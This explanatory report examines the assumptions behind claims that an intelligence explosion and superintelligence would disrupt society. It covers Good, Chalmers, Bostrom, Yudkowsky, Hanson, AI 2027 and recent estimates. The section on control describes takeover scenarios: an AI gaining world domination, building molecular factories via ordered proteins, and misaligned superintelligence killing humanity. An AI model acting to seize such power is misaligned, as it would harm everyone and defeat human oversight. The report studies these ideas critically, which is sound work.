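# The intelligence explosion and superintelligence: what the claim of unprecedented disruption assumes

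## What the claim says and what it takes for granted

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that years of progress come to take months or less. Many people expect that it would lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. The disruption claim is that a system many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more capable than any human would disrupt society in a way no earlier technology has. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker article on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced general readers to the claim's starting point, an AI that learns to improve itself and soon exceeds the human brain's potential "by many orders of magnitude".

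Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the specific mechanism of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The version usually quoted dates from 1965.

### Good's three sentences

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and its argument for an intelligence explosion is three sentences long.

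He starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would have to be much better than the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. This definition does not establish whether anyone can build such a machine.

Next, Good points out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". This limited inference is a good one. Humans built the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work if a better machine is possible. In the same sentence, Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

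"Unquestionably" is the least justified word in Good's passage, because each machine could design a better one without causing an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages only a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, just as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. More generally, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

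In the last of the three sentences, Good says that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some collections of his sayings leave out that condition. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Elsewhere in the paper he adds that the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way". The three sentences don't support that addition because they are only about intelligence, so the disruption claim needs further argument.

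Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's argument and added that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, we reach a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called that point the Singularity. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to run into it, as "an opaque wall across the future". If he is right, nobody can predict the disruption in any detail, which counts against confident forecasts of paradise as much as of ruin. He still wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

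### What would count as superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes it, a superintelligence is an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". A vast lead in a few domains is therefore not enough. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. A calculator is many orders of magnitude better at arithmetic than any human, but no one thinks that this gives it control over the future.

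Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. An emulated scientist running a million times faster than a living one would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system, as a well-run research institute with a billion staff might. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by roughly the margin that separates us from other animals.

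*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter of the book, compares being more intelligent to being a better baker, which can mean baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Its example of a tenfold gain is looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. The guide gives no figure for quality, because it is not obvious how to multiply quality by ten. This is awkward for the disruption claim, whose wording assumes a scale on which one mind can be a thousand or a million times more capable than another.

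The form of superintelligence also matters. Vinge called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it captured the interesting case, because a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a single human insight. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) likewise separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Bostrom, however, thinks that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. If so, the distinction affects how superintelligence develops more than what it can eventually do.

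Some of the ingredients of superintelligence already exist. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that current language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. It adds that identical copies of an AI system could pool what they learn directly, which no human organisation can do, by averaging the adjustments that each copy's experience makes to its internal settings. A large population of such copies would be a collective superintelligence that spent much less time and effort than a human organisation on sharing information through meetings.

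### Computing power and efficiency

The modern version of Good's argument is about how developers build and run AI models. In training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, step by step, until the model does well on a huge body of examples. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both use computing power, or compute, which one can count as the number of elementary calculations that the chips carry out. Researchers also use compute to try out ideas in smaller experiments before they commit to an expensive training run, so Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for experiments as a separate input from compute for training and for inference. If AI systems become the researchers, developers will need inference compute to run them, where they now pay wages to human researchers.

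Developers can build a better model with more chips or with better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and it doubles when the computation needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled nine or ten times in seven years, or about once every nine months. They warn that a fuller account would also consider what models can do with their knowledge and whether the gains depend on a model's size, so the figure is a rough guide to progress at the frontier.

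Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with ten times the chips and methods 700 times as efficient has 7,000 times the effective compute, nearly four orders of magnitude more. This does not imply that the resulting system is 7,000 times as capable, because effective compute measures what goes into a model, not how much ability each unit produces.

Recursive self-improvement, which is supposed to drive the intelligence explosion, means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more in turn, whether or not humans still take part. Cunningham and colleagues found some definitions broad enough to cover almost any technology in history and others narrow enough to require full automation. Under the broad definitions, it has been happening for a long time, so showing that it exists does little to support the claim of unprecedented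 disruption, which depends on how strong the feedback is.

"Intelligence explosion" has a similar problem, because it is used in two senses. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a property of certain equations (singular growth) and presumably not of any machine. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use it more loosely, for a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. If ten years of progress took ten months, and the pace then held steady forever, that would be an explosion in the practical sense but not in the mathematical one. This report always uses the phrase in the practical sense, to mean years of progress in months or less. Even a sound argument that nothing physical can become infinite would not rule out an explosion of this kind.

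### Five assumptions

The claim that Good's machine would throw society into upheaval depends on at least five assumptions. People tend to accept or reject them all together, which is a mistake because each can be true while the next is false.

The argument starts from the assumption that AI can take over AI research. Even complete automation would not necessarily speed that research up. If a company replaced all its researchers with AI systems that did the same work equally well at the same cost, it would get exactly as much research as before.

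For that one needs a further assumption, that research accelerates once AI is doing it. Cheaper and more numerous researchers might bring this about, unless they all end up queueing for the same chips to test their ideas on. But grant the acceleration, and let algorithmic efficiency double every month. It could still be that ability levels off slightly above the best humans. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this case, in which efficiency accelerates under a hard ceiling and capability does not. Each month the company can then build the same machine for half the computation. (That would hardly be a dull outcome, since a billion cheap experts are a kind of collective superintelligence. It is not an individual mind a million times better than ours.)

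The claim also assumes that performance far better than ours is possible. In some tasks it isn't, such as noughts and crosses, which a bright child can play perfectly. Science and strategy may be different, but even there, something other than intelligence may limit a mind far above ours. A drug trial that follows patients for five years would take just as long if the mind running it thought a million times faster than we do.

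This assumes that more intelligence gives more power to change the world. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, bases the assumption on the fact that humans dominate the planet because of their brains, having neither the strongest muscles nor the sharpest teeth. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, lists as a separate proposition in Bostrom's argument the claim that a sufficient lead in intelligence lets one system determine the fate of the world. It also criticizes him for never defining intelligence in a quantifiable way. The criticism seems fair, and without such a definition it is hard to say how large a lead would be sufficient.

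Finally, the change has to be faster than past technological change and different from it. If advanced AI gave its owners about as much new power as steam gave the first industrial countries, and spread over several decades as firms rebuilt their operations around it, intelligence would be a source of enormous power. The claim of unprecedented disruption would still be false, because the world has seen a change of that size and speed before.

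The disruption claim does not depend on all five assumptions. Whether AI can automate and accelerate its own research mainly affects how soon a superintelligence arrives and by what route. Vinge listed other routes, among them computer networks, closer links between humans and computers, and biology. Bostrom thought the transition pivotal "whether abrupt and singular, or more gradual and multi-polar". Somebody who expects humans to build a superintelligence over a century can accept the disruption claim without believing in an intelligence explosion. Read strictly, the claim is that if a superintelligence existed, it would disrupt society as nothing has before. This conditional claim requires only the assumptions about power and about the break with the past. The other three are needed to forecast that the disruption will happen.

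### Four positions

Four positions cover most of the serious disagreement. Those who expect a rapid rise follow Good in thinking that a machine able to improve itself could leave humans far behind in very little time. Bostrom's essay describes a scenario in which this takes "weeks, hours". Those who expect a broad acceleration think the feedback loop of self-improvement must also include chip-making and industry, with growing output paying for more computing power. Others expect diminishing returns, with self-improvement slowing down because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Those who see AI as a normal technology think the decisive process is diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, which takes time however capable the technology is.

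The table is a simplification, since people within each camp hold different views. "Doubts" means that a camp considers an assumption unproven, but its position doesn't depend on the assumption being false.

| Position | AI can take over AI research | Research then accelerates | Much room above human ability | More intelligence gives more power | Change outruns and differs from the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
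| Rapid rise | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Broad acceleration | Accepts | Accepts, if chips and industry grow too | Accepts | Accepts, with industry to match | Accepts |
| Diminishing returns | Accepts, for the sake of argument | Rejects, as a lasting effect | Doubts | Doubts | Doubts |
| Normal technology | Doubts | Doubts | Doubts | Rejects | Rejects |

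## The case for a rapid rise far above human ability

People who expect a rapid rise accept all five assumptions, but none of their arguments supports all five. Some of the arguments support the claim that superintelligence would follow human-level AI, others that it would follow quickly, and others that it would then take control of the world.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's reasoning as a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his name for superintelligence, a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument, slightly shortened, is:

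1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept every premise and still expect no superintelligence before 2200. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

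He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who can plan ahead should be able to do it much faster. He counts only behaviour as intelligence here, so he can set aside the question of whether such a machine would be conscious.

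The second premise depends on whether the method used to make the first human-level AI can be improved to make more intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that getting better at sexual reproduction does not produce cleverer babies, and that a more accurate simulation of a brain is still only as clever as that brain. With machine learning, however, developers can make a system more intelligent by improving the learning algorithm and training for longer. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped at or near the highest possible intelligence.

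The third premise contains the explosion, and Chalmers supports it by induction. If AI1, the first system to surpass its makers, is 10% more intelligent than they are and can therefore build an AI2 that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the same reasoning applies to AI2. Forty-nine such steps give a hundredfold gain. This requires the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good took the thesis for granted. Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument and notes that it could be false if, for example, the gains halve with each generation.

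The thesis can also be true on one scale of intelligence and false on another. Suppose successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on some test. Each score is ten times the last. On a logarithmic scale, however, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers replies that the scale must match our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough, which is reasonable but leaves the thesis about as vague as that intuitive sense.

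Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of system that we can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In response, he points out that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who could design nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad later criticised both Chalmers and Bostrom for doing too little to rule out diminishing returns. The Turing example does seem to fall short, because it suggests that a small advantage can decide whether somebody makes a breakthrough but doesn't show whether the next breakthrough is any harder.

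Chalmers also has a version of the argument that doesn't assume intelligence is a single thing. He argues that any capacity that improves itself will explode, as will any other capacity that rises with it. Programming is an example, since better programmers can write programs that program better still. He finds it plausible that the capacity to do science would explode too, and less plausible that happiness would. This version is more careful than Good's because it treats which other capacities would explode as a separate question.

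Every premise in Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a government ban, or an AI that sees no benefit in creating its successor. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation, or a motivation to prevent the explosion. He also counts shortages of resources as defeaters, which makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds. A company whose AI researchers have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them may face a defeater, and if so, the argument gives no reason to expect an explosion there.

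The argument supports the assumptions that AI can take over AI research and that there is much room above human ability. It gives less support to the assumption of acceleration, for which Chalmers also relies on the premise that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than our brains. He assumes without argument that AI++ would have an enormous impact on the world.

### Bostrom's equation

Chalmers counts generations, and forty-nine generations could take a month or a thousand years. Bostrom's 2014 book brings in time with an equation:

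rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, lists his three speeds for it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

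At first, humans do nearly all the work of improving the system. Once the system does most of it, optimisation power (the effort going into improvement, weighted by its quality) grows with the system's own intelligence. The simplest assumption is that the two are proportional, in which case how fast intelligence grows depends entirely on recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further.

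If recalcitrance is constant, a unit of effort always adds the same amount of intelligence. If effort is also proportional to intelligence, then dI/dt = kI, where I is intelligence and k is a constant. Intelligence then grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time.

If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. Suppose that it falls in inverse proportion, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Then dI/dt = kI², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An endless series of doublings fits into a finite time, which is singular growth. (If recalcitrance stops falling at some floor, growth becomes exponential again, at a higher rate.)

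If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel, so dI/dt = k. Growth is then linear, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table compares these cases, assuming the first doubling takes one year in each.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Growth | Time to reach 2, 4 and 8 times the starting level | Time to reach 1,024 times |
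|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exponential | 1, 2 and 3 years | 10 years |
| Falls in inverse proportion | Faster than exponential | 1, 1.5 and 1.75 years | Just under 2 years |
| Rises in proportion | Linear | 1, 3 and 7 years | 1,023 years |

All three are simple cases of the power-law models that economists use for growth through research. After one year, nobody could tell them apart by looking at the level of intelligence alone.

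Recalcitrance falls if a given amount of thought always produces the same percentage gain, because 10% of a larger number is a larger gain. Chalmers credits an argument of this kind to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that computers which think as well as humans take over the design of new processors. They need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, and so on, so all the doublings together take four years. The laws of physics would stop the process at some point, but Chalmers doubts that human thought is near the limit.

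Bostrom argues both that recalcitrance could be low and that optimisation power will rise sharply. *Superintelligence 6* finds the argument about recalcitrance weak, because it relies mainly on a new AI being able to use computing power that earlier software left unused and to absorb existing human knowledge. A system can gain from each of these only once, and AI developers have probably used much of both already. The case for a fast takeoff therefore rests on optimisation power, which would rise as people became excited about a promising project and put more effort into it, until the system could do most of its own improvement.

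The equation shows what acceleration would require, but it is not by itself evidence for the five assumptions. It assumes that AI takes over AI research, since otherwise optimisation power would not rise with the system's intelligence. It also sets no ceiling on intelligence, and so assumes there is room above human ability.

### The evidence from human evolution

Whether recalcitrance rises or falls is a question of fact, and human intelligence is the only general intelligence whose development we can look back on. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that its history shows no sign of diminishing returns. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier, ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it should have if each further gain in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last. The later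 steps didn't require enormous brains either. Human brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet no chimpanzee has made a bow or a computer.

Yudkowsky, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that most of the difference lies in better mental algorithms, not in size. Evolution found these algorithms by random mutation and recombination, without foresight, and it never got better at designing brains. A self-improving AI would get better at design, because each improvement to the AI also improves the designer. He argues that if a stupid process that never improved got good returns, a clever one that keeps getting cleverer should get explosive returns.

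He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It would die out if k was below 1 and grow by itself if k was above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the delay corresponds to the time between one improvement and the next. A system that can improve itself by rewriting its software or renting more computers does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

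Yudkowsky also argues that minds could be much more capable than ours. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and we write software with brains that evolved for other purposes, such as outwitting one another. It would be strange if such a brain were close to the best possible design.

The evolutionary argument is suggestive but weak on its own. Yudkowsky calls his comparison of the intervals "incredibly oversimplified". He concedes that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period. If so, the later gains took more selection than the dates suggest. Part of our lead over chimpanzees may also come from a single change, the ability to accumulate knowledge from one generation to the next. An AI trained on human writing already benefits from that change and can't get the same gain again.

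If the argument succeeds, it supports the assumptions that research accelerates once AI does it and that abilities far above the human level are possible. It presupposes that AI can take over the research and that engineers face roughly the same difficulty curve as evolution did, though Yudkowsky says the two curves are almost certainly different.

### Millions of copies

More recently, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a frontier AI company, which employs thousands of researchers, cannot quickly train a million more, but it can run as many copies of a finished model as its computing power allows. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal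 capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

They estimate the number of copies from OpenAI's inference compute, which is enough to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, taken here as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

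This estimate covers the amount of work the chips could do, not its quality. It applies only once AI systems match top human researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also assumes that all the inference compute goes to research, so a company that kept serving customers would have fewer AI researchers.

The workforce would then grow without new chips. If better software halves the computation each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and those copies look for further savings. Chan and colleagues think that at full automation even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

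To judge whether so many researchers would speed up AI progress, they suggest imagining the reverse. Progress would probably slow dramatically if the companies had a tenth of their present researchers. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many would help equally. A restaurant with ten cooks would struggle if it lost nine of them, but hiring ninety more may not help much if they all have to share the same oven.

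The paper treats this problem as serious and describes its evidence as preliminary, sometimes mixed and in some cases indirect. To assess diminishing returns, it relies on estimates of how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If that number is above 1, progress keeps speeding up after full automation. The central estimates for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

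For two of the three subfields, the 90% intervals extend well below 1, and at those values progress would fade instead. The data also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on having more chips.

The evidence is mixed on whether bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce one if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do. For tasks that AI finds hard to take over, the case rests only on indirect evidence from a mathematical model in which fast enough automation can overcome such obstacles. The case includes no direct evidence on steps that simply take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more.

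They also do not claim that the explosion has started. AI does a growing share of the work (26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, by the company's own count), but they judge that the resulting productivity gains are still below the threshold. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) fairly sums up their view of such an explosion as "far from certain".

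This argument gives the most concrete support, of all those for a rapid rise, to the assumption that research accelerates once AI does it. It assumes that AI can take over the research, though Chan and colleagues separately cite extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggesting that AI systems could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. AI would not need to be much better than humans at first, because millions of AI researchers at the level of human experts would be enough. Returns to research must eventually fall below 1 as progress nears physical limits, and the paper leaves open how far away those limits are.

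### From superiority to control

Bostrom argues that a company's superintelligence would matter more to the rest of the world than any other impressive product because a project or system so far ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. No government or alliance of governments could then stop the project or system from doing as it pleased.

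He thinks a fast takeoff makes this outcome likely. The faster AI capability grows, the larger the advantage a given head start provides. If capability doubles every year, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the same project is 26 doublings ahead, or about 67 million times as capable. This assumes that the rival cannot steal the leader's methods or copy them from its products. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but they acknowledge that the spread of capabilities to others could preserve the balance.

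Bostrom's argument supports the assumption that more intelligence gives more power. If it is right, the disruption would be unprecedented, since no earlier technology has let one company or state rule everyone else. The argument assumes that AI progress will accelerate and that AI can far exceed human ability, because otherwise nobody would get so far ahead.

Accounts differ on how the advantage would come about. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, which then build faster computers and whatever else it needs. Specialised programs have since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, but no molecular factories have followed, so this ability is evidently not enough on its own. Yudkowsky did say that a superintelligence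 might find a smarter and faster route. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the online essay *Situational Awareness*, describes a more conventional scenario. Superintelligent systems turn from AI research to other fields, solve robotics and make great advances across the sciences within years, and an industrial explosion follows. The chapter also predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage.

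Chan and colleagues are more cautious about this step than about any other. They write that even systems that surpass humans in general may not speed up technological progress much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that the outcome is easy to predict even though nobody can predict the events leading to it. A beginner playing a top chess program cannot predict the program's moves but can be quite sure of losing. They think present methods grow AI systems instead of designing them, so the goals a system ends up with are not the ones its developers wanted. A superintelligence with such goals would use the world's resources for its own ends, and humanity would die as a side effect or because it was in the way.

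The chess comparison is a good reply to the demand for a detailed plan. But in chess both players start with equal forces and the rules are complete, so skill decides nearly everything. The assumption about power is that the world is enough like chess, and the comparison presupposes this as much as it supports it. The book's argument also presupposes that abilities far above human ones are possible, though it doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

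*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives a date for each step in the sequence. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI that is better at programming than any human. By September, its successor is better at AI research too, and hundreds of thousands of copies make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. The scenario then has two possible endings. In one, the United States and China race each other, their AI systems run a booming robot economy, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and regains control of its systems, which leaves a small group of people with extraordinary power.

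In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, graded its predictions for 2025. They found that progress on its numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of its other predictions were on schedule. This is a respectable result for such specific forecasts, but it covers only the part of the scenario in which humans still do most of the research.

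*AI 2027* is a scenario that presupposes all five assumptions, so it cannot support them as an argument could, but it does offer a check on whether they fit together. In the scenario, the company has superhuman AI researchers months before its AI has any factories or weapons. Governments then hand these over to the AI because they are afraid of losing the race.

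## The case for a broad acceleration through research, chips and industry

In *AI 2027* a single company gets far ahead of everyone else, and Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff would make this likely. Other people expect disruption on the same scale without such a lead or a sudden jump. They think AI would speed up research, chip-making and manufacturing in many places at once, and that each of these would then speed up the others.

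### Many small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson defended an early version of this view in 2008 blog posts, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints with Yudkowsky's side of the argument. ("Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.) Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

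Hanson's real-life test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have had such a head start, but the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explains that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

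Hanson expected the same of AI. If AI systems improve mainly by accumulating knowledge and small features, and their developers share standards, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. A runaway project would need a long series of powerful insights into the basic design of AI, each good enough to help it find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough.

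Hanson also pointed out that leaks help competitors catch up. This matters for Bostrom's argument that a six-month lead could become overwhelming. If capability doubles every week, but rivals learn of each advance within a week and can use it at once, the leader is never more than about twice as capable.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, whereas a self-improving AI also improves the designer. This difference makes Engelbart a weaker precedent than Hanson suggested, but it does not show that the improvements would stay inside one project.

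Hanson supported Cyc, an attempt to create AI by building a vast database of logically connected facts, and that bet did badly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, lists Cyc among the easier calls in Yudkowsky's favour. Hanson's broader point has held up better, since language models owe much of their progress to more text and more chips. According to AI Impacts, when Hanson was later asked what could change his view of intelligence, he wanted examples of "lumpy" innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance.

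Hanson still expected disruption. In 2008 he thought past trends pointed to a transition within the next century that would take several years and leave the world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky observed that it is much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with each other than that humans would keep pace with AIs. Hanson answered that AIs would have reason to leave humans alone, because exterminating them would threaten the institutions that keep the peace among the AIs. The two disagreed more about who would end up in control, and how suddenly, than about whether the world would change enormously.

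### Software, chip technology and chip production

Hanson's picture needs a mechanism that would speed up the whole economy. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and better ways to use existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories.

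The loops differ in how long one round takes. A software improvement takes effect once developers have trained a new model, which can take months. A factory has to make chips with a better design before anyone can use them. Increasing production requires new factories, which take years to build. People who hold this view therefore expect the software loop to start first and the production loop last.

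| Loop | What each round waits for | Chance that this loop alone sustains acceleration, in Forethought's estimate | Who would gain power if progress needed this loop and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About 50% | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States |
| Chip technology | Getting a new design into production | About 65% | Also the countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
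| Chip production | Building new factories | About 80% | A much wider group, including China and the Gulf states |

Production is the slowest loop but the most likely to keep accelerating, because it can grow by copying what already exists, while software research needs new ideas, which get harder to find. If robots can build and run factories, doubling the number of robots and factories doubles how many more they can build. Copying alone gives steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the machines then makes growth accelerate.

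The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar result in their review of models in which machines can do essentially all work. They find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it. If they are right, someone who doubts that software can improve itself very far still has to explain why self-copying factories would not transform the economy.

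Forethought's percentages are judgements, and the piece supports them only with qualitative arguments. They are also conditional on AI and robots already being able to do the work in each loop, so they are not forecasts that an acceleration will happen.

### A century of progress in a decade

Chips matter here because they can run AI researchers in every field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calculates how fast total research could grow. The computing power available to run finished models rises about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. For example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by March 2025 a better model cost about four cents. Together, these trends let developers run about 25 times as many copies of a model of a given ability each year.

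Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows 25-fold, or by 2,400%. By this measure, AI research effort grows 600 times faster. The ratio is only about 80 if we compare doubling times, since AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years.

AI could seem unimportant to most sciences until shortly before it dominated them, because growth from a tiny base makes little difference at first. If AI did 1% as much research as humans do, 25-fold annual growth would bring it to 25% after one year and to more than six times the human total after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the human total within two decades, and they give two scenarios for the ten years after that.

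| Yearly growth after AI matches human research effort | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

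To estimate how much technology this research would produce, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model with two kinds of diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's efforts. In this model, a century of progress at the present rate takes ten years if research effort grows at least 600-fold over the decade, or about one doubling a year. In the conservative scenario, research effort doubles more than twice a year, which gives over three hundred years of progress in the decade.

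Much research also depends on experiments, equipment and physical labour, so the paper supposes that the decade would need a 10,000-fold increase in research effort instead of roughly 1,000-fold. The increase in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger.

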